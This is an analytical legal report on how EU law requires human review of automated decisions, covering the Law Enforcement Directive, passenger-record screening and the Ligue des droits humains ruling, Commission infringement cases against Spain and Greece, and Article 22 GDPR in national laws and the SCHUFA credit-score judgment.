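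None of these complaints concerns Article 11. This may mean that the rule works, but it more likely means that few people have tested it. In 2022, the European Commission listed the most frequent complaints under the LED, which were about access to data, correction or deletion, information and storage periods, but not automated decisions. Only four authorities had received a complaint from an organisation acting for an affected person, which might have been the easiest way to challenge software that its targets could not see.

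Data protection authorities have limited means to look for violations. In 2022, around half of them had the equivalent of one to four full-time staff working on the LED, and 16 considered their resources insufficient. In the newer EDPB survey, 17 considered them insufficient, and 20 reported difficulties with expertise or IT when supervising police and other authorities. One wrote that it could not keep up with all the technologies that police forces were using or testing. The Commission warned in 2022 that complaints alone would not be enough to enforce the LED, because it generates far fewer complaints than the GDPR and much police processing is complex. It recommended systematic inspections, which require staff.

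Supervisory authorities could have issued guidance to fill in what Article 11 leaves open, without any change to the statutes. Between January 2022 and August 2025, 18 of the 27 authorities issued guidance or practical tools on the LED. The EDPB's list of topics includes video surveillance, access requests, data security and impact assessments, but not human intervention.

In Belgium, a fault in the rules on access to police data has remained since a court identified it. People cannot ask the police directly for their data and must go through the supervisory authority, which can tell them only that it has carried out the "necessary verifications". The Court of Justice ruled on this system in 2023, and the Belgian authority understood the ruling to mean that people should have direct access. But in 2025, the Brussels Court of Appeal held that only parliament could make that change. Until parliament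 acts, a Belgian who suspects that software made a police decision has little chance of learning from the file whether an officer took part.

### How the EU screens air passengers

The EU adopted a second directive for the police on the same day in April 2016. Directive 2016/681 covers passenger name records (PNR), the information people give when they book a flight, such as their itinerary, contact details and means of payment. Airlines send these records to a passenger information unit in each member state. The unit's software checks every passenger against databases of wanted people and objects. It can also test whether a booking fits "pre-determined criteria", patterns that might indicate terrorism or serious crime.

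Under this directive, a human checks every match, whether or not the passenger asks. According to the European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, the passenger information unit must individually review any positive match "by non-automated means" before passing it to the police or another competent authority. That authority may not take a decision with adverse legal or other significant effects based only on the automated processing.

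The phrase "non-automated means" rules out review by a second computer program, but it does not specify what the human reviewer must do. Suppose the software flags a man who paid cash for a one-way ticket, and an official at the passenger unit clicks "confirm" after eight seconds. A member state that had copied the phrase into its law could have argued that the official had reviewed the match by non-automated means.

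The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) as C-817/19. In *Ligue des droits humains*, decided on 21 June 2022, the Court found that the EU's passenger-data directive seriously interferes with privacy because it subjects everyone who flies to automated assessment without prior suspicion. But the Court upheld the directive by interpreting it narrowly enough to fit the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and human review was central to that interpretation.

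The Court relied on figures from a Commission working document, which showed that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of every six people the software identified were found on individual review to be false matches. With that many errors, the Court reasoned, the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on the human check working properly.

The review changed the outcome in most cases, so it was not nominal by this report's definition. Its quality is harder to judge, because the figures do not show whether the remaining sixth had anything to do with crime, or how many dangerous passengers the software missed. Many false matches may also have been easy to spot, such as when a passenger shared a name with a wanted person. The judgment gives no breakdown by country, so the average could hide a unit that confirmed nearly every match.

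### What the Court required of reviewers

Under the CJEU's ruling, the unit may send the cash-paying passenger's match to the police only if the review finds something that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. The reviewer must also check for discrimination. If there is reason to believe that the software produced a discriminatory result, the unit must not share the match. The same duties apply when a match comes from a database of wanted people.

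Member states must adopt clear and precise rules that guide and support reviewers, and must ensure that the unit sets objective review criteria. One purpose is to make practice uniform within each unit, so that the outcome for a passenger does not depend on which reviewer handles the case. The unit must also document its processing, including the human review, so that it can check its own work and others can verify that it was lawful.

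The judgment requires the police to take the result of the individual review into account before they make a decision that seriously affects the passenger and, where applicable, to prefer it to the software's result. Article 11 LED contains no similar rule, so an officer who reconsiders the automated stadium ban has no instruction about how much weight to give the software's match.

The passenger must be able to understand enough about how the assessment criteria and programs work, and about the criteria the human reviewer uses, to decide whether to go to court. The authorities do not have to disclose the criteria themselves at this stage. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is under threat.

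The CJEU read "pre-determined" criteria as excluding machine learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. Individual review would then be liable to become redundant, and the passenger might lose an effective remedy. This reading probably still permits a model that is trained once and then frozen, because it would not change its own criteria. But a frozen model can be just as hard to understand, and a reviewer who cannot see why it flagged the passenger would have difficulty applying any objective test.

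The rules are stricter when the police later ask the unit for stored passenger data. Except in duly justified urgent cases, a court or an independent administrative authority must approve the disclosure beforehand. In its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), the EDPB advises that neither an independent officer within the investigating authority nor a special section of another body that is not itself independent would be enough. For the initial match, the reviewer can work for the unit that runs the software.

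Critics have attacked the judgment for different reasons. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, objects that the Court left member states wide discretion over what counts as clear and precise review criteria. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* argues that some of the limits the Court added lack support in the directive's text, and notes that the Court seems to have introduced a duty to notify passengers about matches. Both objections can be right, because the Court added a great deal to three words about non-automated means but still left each country to decide what a reviewer should look for in a passenger's booking.

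Even so, the rule gained meaning by this report's test, because reviewers now have a threshold to apply and a record to keep, and a passenger's lawyer can ask for both. But the Court's account of the reviewer's duties sets no minimum review time and requires no qualifications, so an official who completed a good checklist in eight seconds might still comply on paper.

### How states responded to the judgment

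Within months of the judgment, members of the European Parliament expressed concern that states were trying to circumvent it. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reported that they raised this at a parliamentary committee meeting on 8 November 2022, where the Commission assured them that the states wanted to comply. Much of the discussion concerned flights within the EU, for which the Court had limited the collection of passenger data.

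More than two years later, the EDPB found that some member states had started to adapt, but there was "still a substantial lack of implementation efforts". It urged states to change both their practice and their statutes, and advised them to adopt clear and precise rules on what passengers may learn about the automated processing and the human review. Its statement names no countries, so it does not show which states have given their reviewers objective criteria.

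The delay may be partly due to procedure. A new directive comes with a deadline, and states must notify the Commission of the laws they adopt. A judgment that interprets an old directive creates no new deadline or duty to notify. A national statute that copied "non-automated means" in 2018 still matches the directive word for word, so comparing the two texts would reveal no problem, although the phrase now means much more than it did when parliament adopted it.

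The review criteria are also easier to introduce and to keep from the public than the Court's other requirements. A state has to amend its law and delete records to stop keeping every passenger's data for five years, but a passenger unit can quickly write a checklist for its reviewers without publishing it. Some units may therefore treat matches much as the Court wants even though their national laws have not changed. However, the Court required the member states themselves to set clear rules, and passengers cannot rely on a checklist they don't know exists.

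EU legislators moved some of the rules into a regulation. In March 2024, the Parliament and the Council agreed on regulations governing advance passenger information, mainly the identity and flight data that airlines collect at check-in. One sets criteria for selecting flights within the EU, in line with the judgment, and prevails over the PNR Directive where the two overlap. The duty to review matches stayed in the directive, so it still depends on national law and on the authorities that supervise the passenger units.

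The EDPB warned that national supervisory authorities "reserve the right to take appropriate actions" against incompatible laws and practices. In Belgium, where the case began, a supervisory body for police data has this role. The EDPB reports that this body has eight or nine staff fully available to oversee the passenger information unit, 178 local police forces, a federal police force with 52 entities and the general police inspectorate.

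## What infringement actions corrected and what they left alone

The Belgian supervisory body can inspect a police force, but it cannot make parliament change the law. The European Commission can try to get the law changed by taking the member state to court in an infringement procedure. Anyone can send the Commission a complaint for free, but nobody can force it to act on one. Even if it did, the case would be between the Commission and the state, so it would not lift a fan's automated stadium ban, though it might change the law for later fans.

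### From a letter to a fine

The Commission often starts by talking to the government, in what it calls a pre-infringement dialogue. The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026) reports 332 such dialogues between August 2025 and July 2026, with a resolution rate of 74%.

The formal procedure opens with a letter of formal notice, in which the Commission tells the government what it thinks the government has breached and normally gives it two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can send a reasoned opinion, in which it sets out its full legal case and sets another deadline. If the case goes to court, the Commission cannot add complaints that it left out of these earlier documents.

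If the state still does not comply, the Commission can refer it to the Court of Justice under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Relatively few cases get that far. In 2025, the Commission opened 552 procedures and referred 71 cases to the Court (Bonini, 2026, *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases*).

The first judgment normally just declares that the state has breached EU law. The Court cannot rewrite the national statute. If the state does not comply with the judgment, the Commission sends another letter and can then go back to the Court under Article 260(2) TFEU. The Court can only then order the state to pay a lump sum for past delay, a daily penalty until it complies, or both.

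Since December 2009, Article 260(3) has allowed the Commission to ask for financial penalties in the first court case if a state has not notified the measures that transpose a directive. In a 2019 judgment against Belgium about high-speed networks, the Court limited this power to cases where measures are clearly missing or do not cover the whole territory. The Court does not use Article 260(3) to examine whether the notified measures are correct. A state with no police data law can therefore owe money after one judgment, while a state whose law gets human intervention wrong normally has to lose in court and then ignore the ruling before it owes anything.

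The boundary is debatable for a rule like Article 11 of the LED. If a national act prohibits automated police decisions but grants no right to human intervention, one could say either that a measure is clearly missing or that the state has transposed the article incorrectly, and the choice could make a difference of millions of euros.

### Three faults and how to prove them

Suppose three countries let software issue stadium bans. The first has never written the Law Enforcement Directive into national law. The second has a law, but it omits the right to human intervention. The third grants the right, but its officers confirm every ban within seconds without opening the file. A banned fan may be equally badly off in all three, but the Commission would have a much easier case against the first country than against the third.

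The Commission can prove that a state has notified no law mainly by checking what it has received, and it can do this for many states at once. The government has little to argue about, since the issue is whether it notified a law. In September 2026 the Commission sent letters to 18 countries over one set of electricity market rules, as The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reported.

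Incorrect transposition takes more work to prove, because the Commission has the burden of proof and the government can reply that the missing rule is elsewhere. The European Commission noted in 2022 that states had spread their transposition of the LED over several kinds of law. In the second country, the Commission would therefore have to read both the police act and the stadium act before it could safely say that the right was missing.

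Governments can also argue that their courts would read an unclear law correctly. The European Commission's *May Infringements package* (2022) describes such a dispute with the Netherlands, over who may ask the authorities to act on environmental damage. The Dutch government replied that its law covered everyone the directive mentions. The Commission answered that the legislation did not make this clear enough, because the coverage depended on interpretation. The Commission had sent its first letter in July 2020, and the dispute was still open in May 2022.

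When a national law is correct but badly applied, the Commission needs evidence beyond the text of the law. The Court generally expects it to show a practice that is to some degree consistent and general, so one officer's carelessness would not be enough. In the same package, the Commission could use monitoring station data to show that Croatia's air quality measures were not working, since the stations still recorded too many fine particles in several zones. But the LED does not require police forces to publish how often officers overturn automated decisions or how long they spend on each one.

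Research on police practice could help the Commission decide where to look. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights' *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026), the full report that followed preliminary findings in May, covers all member states and points to problems with understanding the rules, with the role and resources of data protection officers, and with supervision. To win a case against the third country, the Commission would still need to know what officers there did with fans' requests.

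### Missing laws and dependent regulators

In December 1999, more than a year after the deadline for the 1995 Directive, the Commission decided to sue France, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands for failing to notify all the necessary measures. The Commission recorded the outcomes in 2003. Germany and the Netherlands notified laws in 2001, and the Commission closed their cases. Ireland notified a partial law that year and later passed a complete one. Luxembourg lost in court, and its new law entered into force in 2002.

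The Commission dropped its case against France because France notified its 1978 act. The act lacked the exceptions in Article 15, but the case was only about France's failure to notify a law.

The Commission's main victories on the content of the 1995 Directive concerned the independence of regulators. Article 28 required supervisory authorities to act "with complete independence", and the Court ruled that three states had breached it. In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), decided in March 2010, the breach was that regional governments oversaw the authorities that supervised private companies. Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies they supervised. The Court held that they had to be free from any outside influence, including the state's, and that the risk of political influence alone was enough to breach the rule.

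*Commission v Austria* (C-614/10), decided in October 2012, concerned a data protection authority whose managing member was a federal official under a superior's supervision. Its staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, and the Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority and ended the commissioner's six-year term early. The Court ruled against Hungary in April 2014 (C-288/12).

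These cases suggest that the Commission can enforce vague words when the evidence of a breach is easy to find. "Complete independence" is about as abstract as "human intervention", yet the Court gave it a demanding meaning. The Commission could establish from statutes who supervised the German authorities, and from dates that the Hungarian commissioner had left before his term ended. It is much harder for the Commission to establish whether an officer seriously reconsidered a stadium ban.

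Sweden's case shows how long it took to impose a penalty without the shortcut, and that the Commission will enforce a directive whatever its merits. The Data Retention Directive of 2006 made states require telecoms companies to store records of everyone's communications. Sweden had not transposed it, and the Court found a breach in February 2010. Swedish rules took effect only in May 2012. A penalty required a second judgment, *Commission v Sweden* (C-270/11), in which the Court ordered Sweden in May 2013 to pay a lump sum of €3 million for the delay. In April 2014, the Court annulled the directive because it interfered too much with fundamental rights.

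### What the delay cost Spain

The Commission opened procedures against 19 member states in July 2018, two months after the deadline for transposing the LED. On 25 July 2019 it acted against states that were still behind, deciding to refer Greece and Spain to the Court and sending a letter to Germany because only 10 of the 16 federal states had adopted measures by the deadline (Wahl (2019), in *Infringement Proceedings for Not Having Transposed EU Data Protection Directive*).

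Greece passed a law the next month. Spain did not, and the Commission's action reached the Court on 4 September 2019, according to *European Commission v Kingdom of Spain* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021). The Commission's 2022 review wrongly dates the referral to 2021. *Spain Must Pay for Non-Transposition of EU Data Protection Directive* (Wahl, 2021) explains that Spain did not contest the failure but cited its political circumstances in its defence. It had held two general elections in 2019 and had a caretaker government for much of the year. The Court does not accept such domestic difficulties as an excuse.

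On 25 February 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Spain to pay a lump sum of €15 million and a penalty of €89,000 a day (*Judgment in Case C-658/19 Commission v Spain*, 2021). It was the first time the Court had imposed both at once under Article 260(3) TFEU.

In such cases the Commission proposes the sums and the Court sets them, but the Court cannot exceed the proposal. For the daily penalty, the Commission multiplied a flat rate of €3,105 by 10 for seriousness (on a scale of 1 to 20), by 1.4 for about fourteen months of delay, and by 2.06 for Spain's size. The result was €89,548.20, close to what the Court ordered. For the lump sum, the Commission asked for €21,321 for each day from the deadline to the judgment, or about €21.9 million over 1,025 days. This was roughly €7 million more than the Court imposed. The Court weighed the seriousness and duration of the breach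 and Spain's ability to pay, but gave no formula.

Spain's new law is dated 26 May 2021, 90 days after the judgment. If Spain had needed 100 days, the daily penalty would have added €8.9 million, for a total of €23.9 million. The actual amount depends on when the Commission considered the breach to be over.

The threat of penalties did bring the human-oversight rule into Spanish law. Article 14 of the new act prohibits solely automated police decisions unless a statute authorises them, and requires that statute to include a right to human intervention. But the judgment did not depend on this rule. Spain would also have stopped the daily penalty by passing a law that looked complete but handled human intervention badly, and Greece had already done something similar.

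### The Greek case

Greece also received a letter in July 2018. A year later, the Commission referred Greece to the Court and asked for a lump sum of €5,287.50 for each day of delay, with a minimum of €1.31 million, according to Competition Policy International. The Greek parliament adopted Law 4624/2019 within about a month. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that had already complained to the Commission about the delay, then complained about the law's content.

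*Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report* (Chelioudakis, 2024) gives the history. Article 52 of the new law allowed a solely automated decision with serious effects only if a law authorised it. It did not require the authorising law to provide safeguards, or give the person a right to human intervention. The Commission's 2022 review found the same omission in some other national laws.

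Chelioudakis also signed the complaint for Homo Digitalis, so he is not a neutral source, but the Greek data protection authority agreed with him about Article 52. In a January 2020 opinion, it found that the law had transposed Article 11 inadequately because it omitted the safeguards, including human intervention. It also criticised the same article's rule on automated decisions that use sensitive data, where the legislator had copied the directive's phrase "appropriate measures" without saying what they were.

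Homo Digitalis complained on 24 October 2019. On 26 June 2020, the European Commission (2020) replied that it was discussing the law with the Greek authorities and would report back later that year. It did not send its letter of formal notice until April 2022, almost thirty months after the complaint. The letter covered the law's scope, storage limits, the legal basis for processing, the contact details of data protection officers, and the safeguards in Article 11.

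Public statements about the case made it easy to miss that it concerned human intervention. The Commission has not published the letter. Its press statement, quoted in *Highlights from the Past Weeks* by the German internet industry association eco, mentioned scope and storage limits "among others". Homo Digitalis named the same two issues when it celebrated the news. Article 11 appeared in a footnote to the Commission's review that July and in a later opinion of the Greek authority, which had evidently seen the letter.

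Greece amended its law in December 2022 with Law 5002/2022, which added an article on the legal basis for police processing and rewrote the one on sensitive data. It remains uncertain whether the law also added human intervention to Article 52, the amendment that a fan banned by an automated decision would need. Chelioudakis concluded in August 2024 that the amended law was still "weak in several critical areas". One of his examples is an article that still lets police rely on consent, though someone facing the police rarely has a free choice.

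The complaint to Brussels did more than complaints made in Greece could have done in the same period. Four of the 768 complaints the Greek authority received between October 2020 and April 2024 concerned the Law Enforcement Directive (LED).

In April 2022 the Commission also sent letters to three other states. It wrote to Finland and Sweden because their laws did not give people an effective remedy before a court, and to Germany because of a gap in the rules for its federal police. In May it sent Germany another letter because several federal and regional laws did not give supervisory authorities effective powers to correct breaches.

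For all four countries, the 2022 letters are the last formal step that can be documented as of early December 2026. The Commission may have closed the cases since then. It closes many cases without describing them, including most of the 94 in its May 2022 package, and the Greek amendments may have satisfied it.

### Where the actions cluster

| Action | Fault | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
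| Five states, 1999 | No complete law notified | 1995 Directive | Four cases ended with notified laws; Luxembourg lost in court |
| Germany 2010, Austria 2012, Hungary 2014 | Law or conduct contrary to the directive | Independence of regulators | Court found a breach in each |
| Sweden, 2010 and 2013 | No law notified | Data retention | €3 million |
| 19 states, 2018 | No law notified | LED | Most passed laws; Spain had to pay |
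| Germany, 2019 and April 2022 | Incomplete transposition | LED in the federal states; federal police | First case closed; last known step in the second is a letter |
| Finland and Sweden, April 2022 | Incorrect transposition | Access to a court | Last known step is a letter |
| Greece, April 2022 | Incorrect transposition | Five points, including safeguards for automated decisions | Greece amended its law; last known step is a letter |
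| Germany, May 2022 | Incorrect transposition | Powers of regulators | Last known step is a letter |

The table contains 34 cases, counting each state separately in each row and Germany's 2019 and April 2022 cases as two. In 27 of them, the state had notified no law or an incomplete one. Four concern the independence or powers of regulators, and two concern access to a court. Only the Greek case involves human review, as one of its five points.

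The table covers a selection of prominent cases, so the proportions are only a rough guide. The natural place to check them is the public register of infringement decisions, which the European Commission (2026) recommends for the history of each case. But a register entry typically names the directive and the stage of the procedure, not every article in dispute, so a search for human intervention would probably miss even the Greek case. A thorough check would require the letters themselves, which the Commission does not normally publish.

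The Commission's announced decisions support part of the pattern, and they also show that it is willing to litigate over the content of rights. In December 2025 it decided to take Poland to the Court over a directive on access to a lawyer in criminal proceedings, partly because Polish law did not meet the directive's strict rules on confidential communication with the lawyer. *Current Infringement Proceedings in Justice and Home Affairs* (Wahl, 2025) reports that the Commission also opened cases against Bulgaria, Hungary and Poland over legal aid. In Poland, suspects could not count on legal aid in the early stages of police investigations.

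The Commission therefore does enforce the content of some directives. Those on lawyers and legal aid specify when the person must get help and what the authorities must not do, so the Commission can compare a national law with them point by point. With Article 11, it can show that a national law omits the words "human intervention", as it did with Greece, but if the words are present, the directive gives it almost nothing else to check. The Commission could have gone to court over an administrative practice of inadequate human review, but no such case has come to light.

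The Commission can still easily pursue states for failing to set up required institutions under a regulation, which states do not have to transpose. In December 2024, it sent reasoned opinions to ten states that had not designated authorities for the Data Governance Act, an EU regulation on data sharing, or had not proved that those authorities had the necessary powers (European Commission's *Commission calls on 10 Member States to comply with the Data Governance* (2024)). States have also been late in designating authorities under the AI Act.

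### Why the Commission picks these cases, and what its critics reply

Since 2017, the Commission's policy has been to prioritise the most serious breaches that significantly affect citizens and businesses. The 2016 policy document singles out national rules that leave people without effective redress and failures to notify national laws. The policy leaves many individual cases of bad application to national courts and authorities. The LED cases fit this policy well.

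There is a reasonable argument for focusing infringement actions on missing laws, regulators' independence and access to courts. A missing law affects everyone in the country, and without an independent regulator or access to a court, people cannot enforce any of their data protection rights, including the right to human intervention. Officials in Brussels are also badly placed to judge how a local police officer reviewed a file. In 2022, the European Commission said that the number of infringement procedures is not necessarily a good measure of its enforcement work, because it also tries to prevent breaches by helping states early on.

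The argument's weakness is that it relies on national bodies to do the rest. Many of the supervisory authorities responsible for the police say they lack staff, and few people complain to them. If the Commission leaves nominal review to these authorities and they act only on complaints, probably nobody will examine it.

The European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* (resolution of 29 April 2026) criticises the policy more broadly. Parliament accuses the Commission of "reluctance" to go to court even over clear and persistent breaches, and calls its choice of cases selective and its criteria opaque. It wants the Commission to publish criteria for choosing cases, especially those about serious or systemic violations of fundamental rights, and to move beyond "formalistic, procedural monitoring" of transposition by examining whether laws achieve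 their aims. Parliament has an interest in more control over the Commission, but the Greek letter supports its complaint about transparency.

The Commission has since opened more procedures, with 874 in the twelve months to July 2026 compared with 567 in the whole of 2024, and had close to 2,000 cases pending. These figures are stronger evidence against the criticism that it is reluctant to act than against the criticism that it is selective, because a large batch of letters about missed deadlines raises the total without anyone examining what a national law says.

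Another Commission priority, a "Pact against gold-plating" now in preparation, could discourage states from making their rules on human review more precise. Gold-plating means adding national requirements to EU rules. A law that gave claimants a fresh review by a second caseworker within ten days would be a useful addition, but a government could easily count it as gold-plating and leave it out.

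Parliament also asked the Commission to report cases in which it decides not to act. Such reports would be particularly useful for Article 11, because Greece is the only state known to have received a letter about the missing right to human intervention. The Commission may have settled the matter privately with the others, found the right in their police acts, or decided that it had more urgent cases.

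## How national laws and courts shaped Article 22 of the GDPR

The same text of Article 22 of the GDPR has applied in every member state since May 2018, so the Commission has no national versions to compare with the original. But if software refuses someone's housing benefit, what they can demand still differs between France, Sweden and Finland.

Some of this variation is deliberate. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions with serious effects only where a contract makes them necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. The last exception, in Article 22(2)(b), is an opening clause that lets each national parliament choose which automated decisions to authorise and what "suitable measures" will protect the people affected. Most automated decisions about benefits and taxes depend on this exception, because public authorities act under statutes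 rather than contracts.

The article's wording is also weakest there, because it does not expressly guarantee human intervention. Recital 71 mentions human intervention as a safeguard for all three exceptions, but recitals are not binding on their own. In 2018, a parliament could plausibly have authorised automated refusals and offered claimants some other protection instead of human intervention.

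National practice also varies because the GDPR took the word "solely" from the 1995 Directive without defining it. Courts and supervisory authorities interpreted the word in their own cases, so practice could diverge without new legislation. Those interpretations do not appear in national statutes.

### What parliaments had done by 2019

Gianclaudio Malgieri compared the national laws implementing the GDPR in *Automated Decision-Making in the EU Member States* (2019). He found that nine of the 28 countries then in the EU had specific provisions on automated decisions: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovenia and the United Kingdom. The other nineteen, including Italy, Spain, Poland and Sweden, had not used the opening clause in these laws.

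Most of the nine relied on the safeguards already in Article 22: human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to contest the decision. This extended these rights to decisions authorised by law, so it did more than copy the GDPR's text.

Malgieri identified three more inventive approaches. France and Hungary gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Ireland and the United Kingdom regulated the procedure for having a human review them. Slovenia required a form of human rights impact assessment.

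The United Kingdom had the most precise procedure for human intervention. An organisation that took an automated decision authorised by law had to notify the person in writing. The person then had a month to ask it to reconsider, or to take a new decision that was not solely automated. The organisation had to consider any information the person sent and report the outcome in writing. A person could have followed these steps without a lawyer. The United Kingdom has since left the EU, and in 2025 its parliament voted to replace the rules.

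The count of nine may not be exact. Slovenia did not adopt its data protection act until December 2022, so the comparison can only have covered a draft. A survey of data protection acts can also miss provisions in other laws. Poland changed its banking law in 2019 to let banks take automated credit decisions if applicants could get an explanation and human intervention, and Sweden had authorised automated decisions in its general law on administrative procedure. The Commission's review of the police directive probably missed such provisions.

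### Four ways to authorise an automated decision

France has kept its stricter 1978 rule for courts in Article 47 of its data protection act. Under the same article, public authorities may take solely automated decisions about individuals, but may not use sensitive data to do so. A decision is void unless it states that an algorithm produced it. The authority must also understand its system well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled the person's case.

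The French act bars authorities from deciding an administrative appeal against these decisions by automated means alone, though it does not use the phrase "human intervention". If software refuses the woman's housing benefit, a person has to decide her appeal, but the act does not specify how thoroughly that person must review the case.

A separate French provision requires authorities to disclose their use of an algorithm even when an official takes part in the decision. On request, they must also disclose the data used, the parameters and their weights, and how much the algorithm contributed to the decision. There are exceptions for matters such as national security. The official who confirmed a refusal after eight seconds might take the case outside Article 22, but his office would still have to tell the claimant about the software. This is an advantage for her because most of her GDPR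 information rights about the automated decision apply only if it was based "solely" on automated processing.

France's Constitutional Council upheld these rules in June 2018 but barred authorities from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and validation. The EU's Court of Justice set a similar limit for passenger screening four years later.

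Germany's data protection act contains a much narrower authorisation. Section 37 allows automated decisions about payments under insurance contracts in two situations. The first is when the insurer grants the request. This is useful for car accident claims, because the injured person often has no contract with the driver's insurer and so falls outside the GDPR's contract exception. The second is when the insurer applies binding fee rules for medical treatment. If a patient claims €300 for a doctor's bill and the software allows only €240, the insurer must offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. It must tell the patient about these rights no later than in the notice that cuts the payment.

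The first situation carries no right to human intervention. The 1995 Directive likewise required no safeguards when a person's request was granted, and Bygrave's objection to that rule applies here too.

Germany's rules on automated decisions about public benefits, including housing benefit, are in Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code rather than in the data protection act, which contains the rules for insurers. Section 31a lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if nothing in the individual case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must consider relevant facts the claimant reports that the automated procedure would miss.

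Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act addresses automated decisions in one section. Since July 2018, section 28 has allowed one official, several officials together or an automated process to take a decision. The section contains no safeguards written for automation. The act also has general guarantees, such as the duty to give reasons and the right to appeal to a court, but these existed for human decisions too, and it is doubtful whether they amount to the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires the authorising law to lay down.

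Finland took longer to legislate and wrote much more extensive rules. In 2019 its deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration for automating decisions without a proper legal basis. Under rules in force since May 2023, authorities may automate a decision only if the case requires no individual discretion, or if an official has already assessed the parts that require it. The decision must follow processing rules that people drew up in advance from the applicable law. In practice, this prevents a machine-learning model from deciding the case. A person who gets an unfavourable decision must normally be able to ask the authority for a free, non-automated review.

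| Statute | Automated decisions it allows | When a human must take part | Special duty to inform the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, data protection act, Article 47 | Administrative decisions that use no sensitive data | Deciding an administrative appeal | Notice that an algorithm was used; explanation of how it handled the case |
| Germany, data protection act, section 37 | Some payments under insurance contracts | On request, if the insurer applies fee rules and does not pay in full | Notice of the right to human intervention when the insurer refuses full payment |
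| Sweden, Administrative Procedure Act, section 28 | Administrative decisions in general | No special rule | None in the section |
| Finland, Administrative Procedure Act, chapter 8b | Cases with no discretion left to exercise | Assessing any discretionary part beforehand; deciding a request for review | Notice that the authority decided the case automatically |

The Finnish and French rules are clearer than the EU text because an official can tell which cases must go to a person. The Swedish section clearly sets out what the authority may do, but not what the claimant can ask for. All four rules concern decisions that everyone accepts are automated, so they don't settle whether the official's eight seconds count as human involvement.

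### How a credit score became a decision

The Court of Justice of the EU first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

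OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she sued it in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice answered on 7 December 2023, more than five years after the complaint.

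The Court divided Article 22(1) into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The 1995 Directive's separate condition, that the processing must evaluate "certain personal aspects", was no longer among them.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court concluded that the concept was broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. It noted that Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect people even if they have no legal effect, and that recital 71 includes a "measure" among possible decisions.

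The second condition was easily met. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the referring court had already described the calculation as automated in its question. The Court did not have to establish how long a bank employee looked at OQ's application, because it was examining SCHUFA's decision rather than the lender's.

For the third condition, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though the bank sent the refusal.

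The Court supported this reading with the purpose of the rule. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation of their score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it because SCHUFA had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Companies could also avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

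The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions even if nobody complains. Even with an exception, the company would still have to meet the GDPR's other duties for automated decisions (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The ruling helps people in OQ's position, but it makes the right to human intervention awkward to apply. The GDPR requires the intervention to come from the controller, which for the score is SCHUFA. Someone at SCHUFA can correct the data or reconsider the score, but cannot grant the loan. An applicant might have to persuade SCHUFA to change the score and then ask the bank to reconsider the application.

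The Court also left unclear how often a user must follow a score before "draws strongly" applies. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but the Court did not say whether refusal in 70% of cases would be, or whether to count all applications or only those with poor scores. Two national courts could therefore accept the ruling and still treat the same software differently.

### What the Court left to Wiesbaden

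Section 31 of the German data protection act regulates scoring. Among other things, it requires a scientifically recognised method and relevant data, and prohibits scores based only on addresses. Germany could argue that section 31 was a national law authorising automated decisions under Article 22(2)(b). The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, partly because the section regulates the use of a score, not its calculation.

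The Court of Justice of the EU left it to the Wiesbaden court to determine whether section 31 authorises automated decisions at all and, if so, whether it meets the GDPR's conditions. If section 31 were incompatible with the GDPR, SCHUFA would have no legal basis under it and would be breaching the prohibition.

Reading Article 22(2)(b) together with recital 71, the Court held that the suitable measures in such a law must include at least the rights to human intervention, to express one's view and to challenge the decision. This closed much of the gap in the article's wording. Since December 2023, a parliament that authorises automated benefit refusals cannot safely treat human intervention as optional, and Sweden's single section looks harder to defend than it did in 2018.

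The judgment also requires national laws to respect the GDPR's general principles and its list of legal grounds for using data. Member states may not add rules on how those grounds apply when an organisation relies on consent, a contract or its own legitimate interests. They also may not decide in advance how a company's interests weigh against a person's. A detailed national scoring law might therefore breach EU law even if it helps applicants understand their position.

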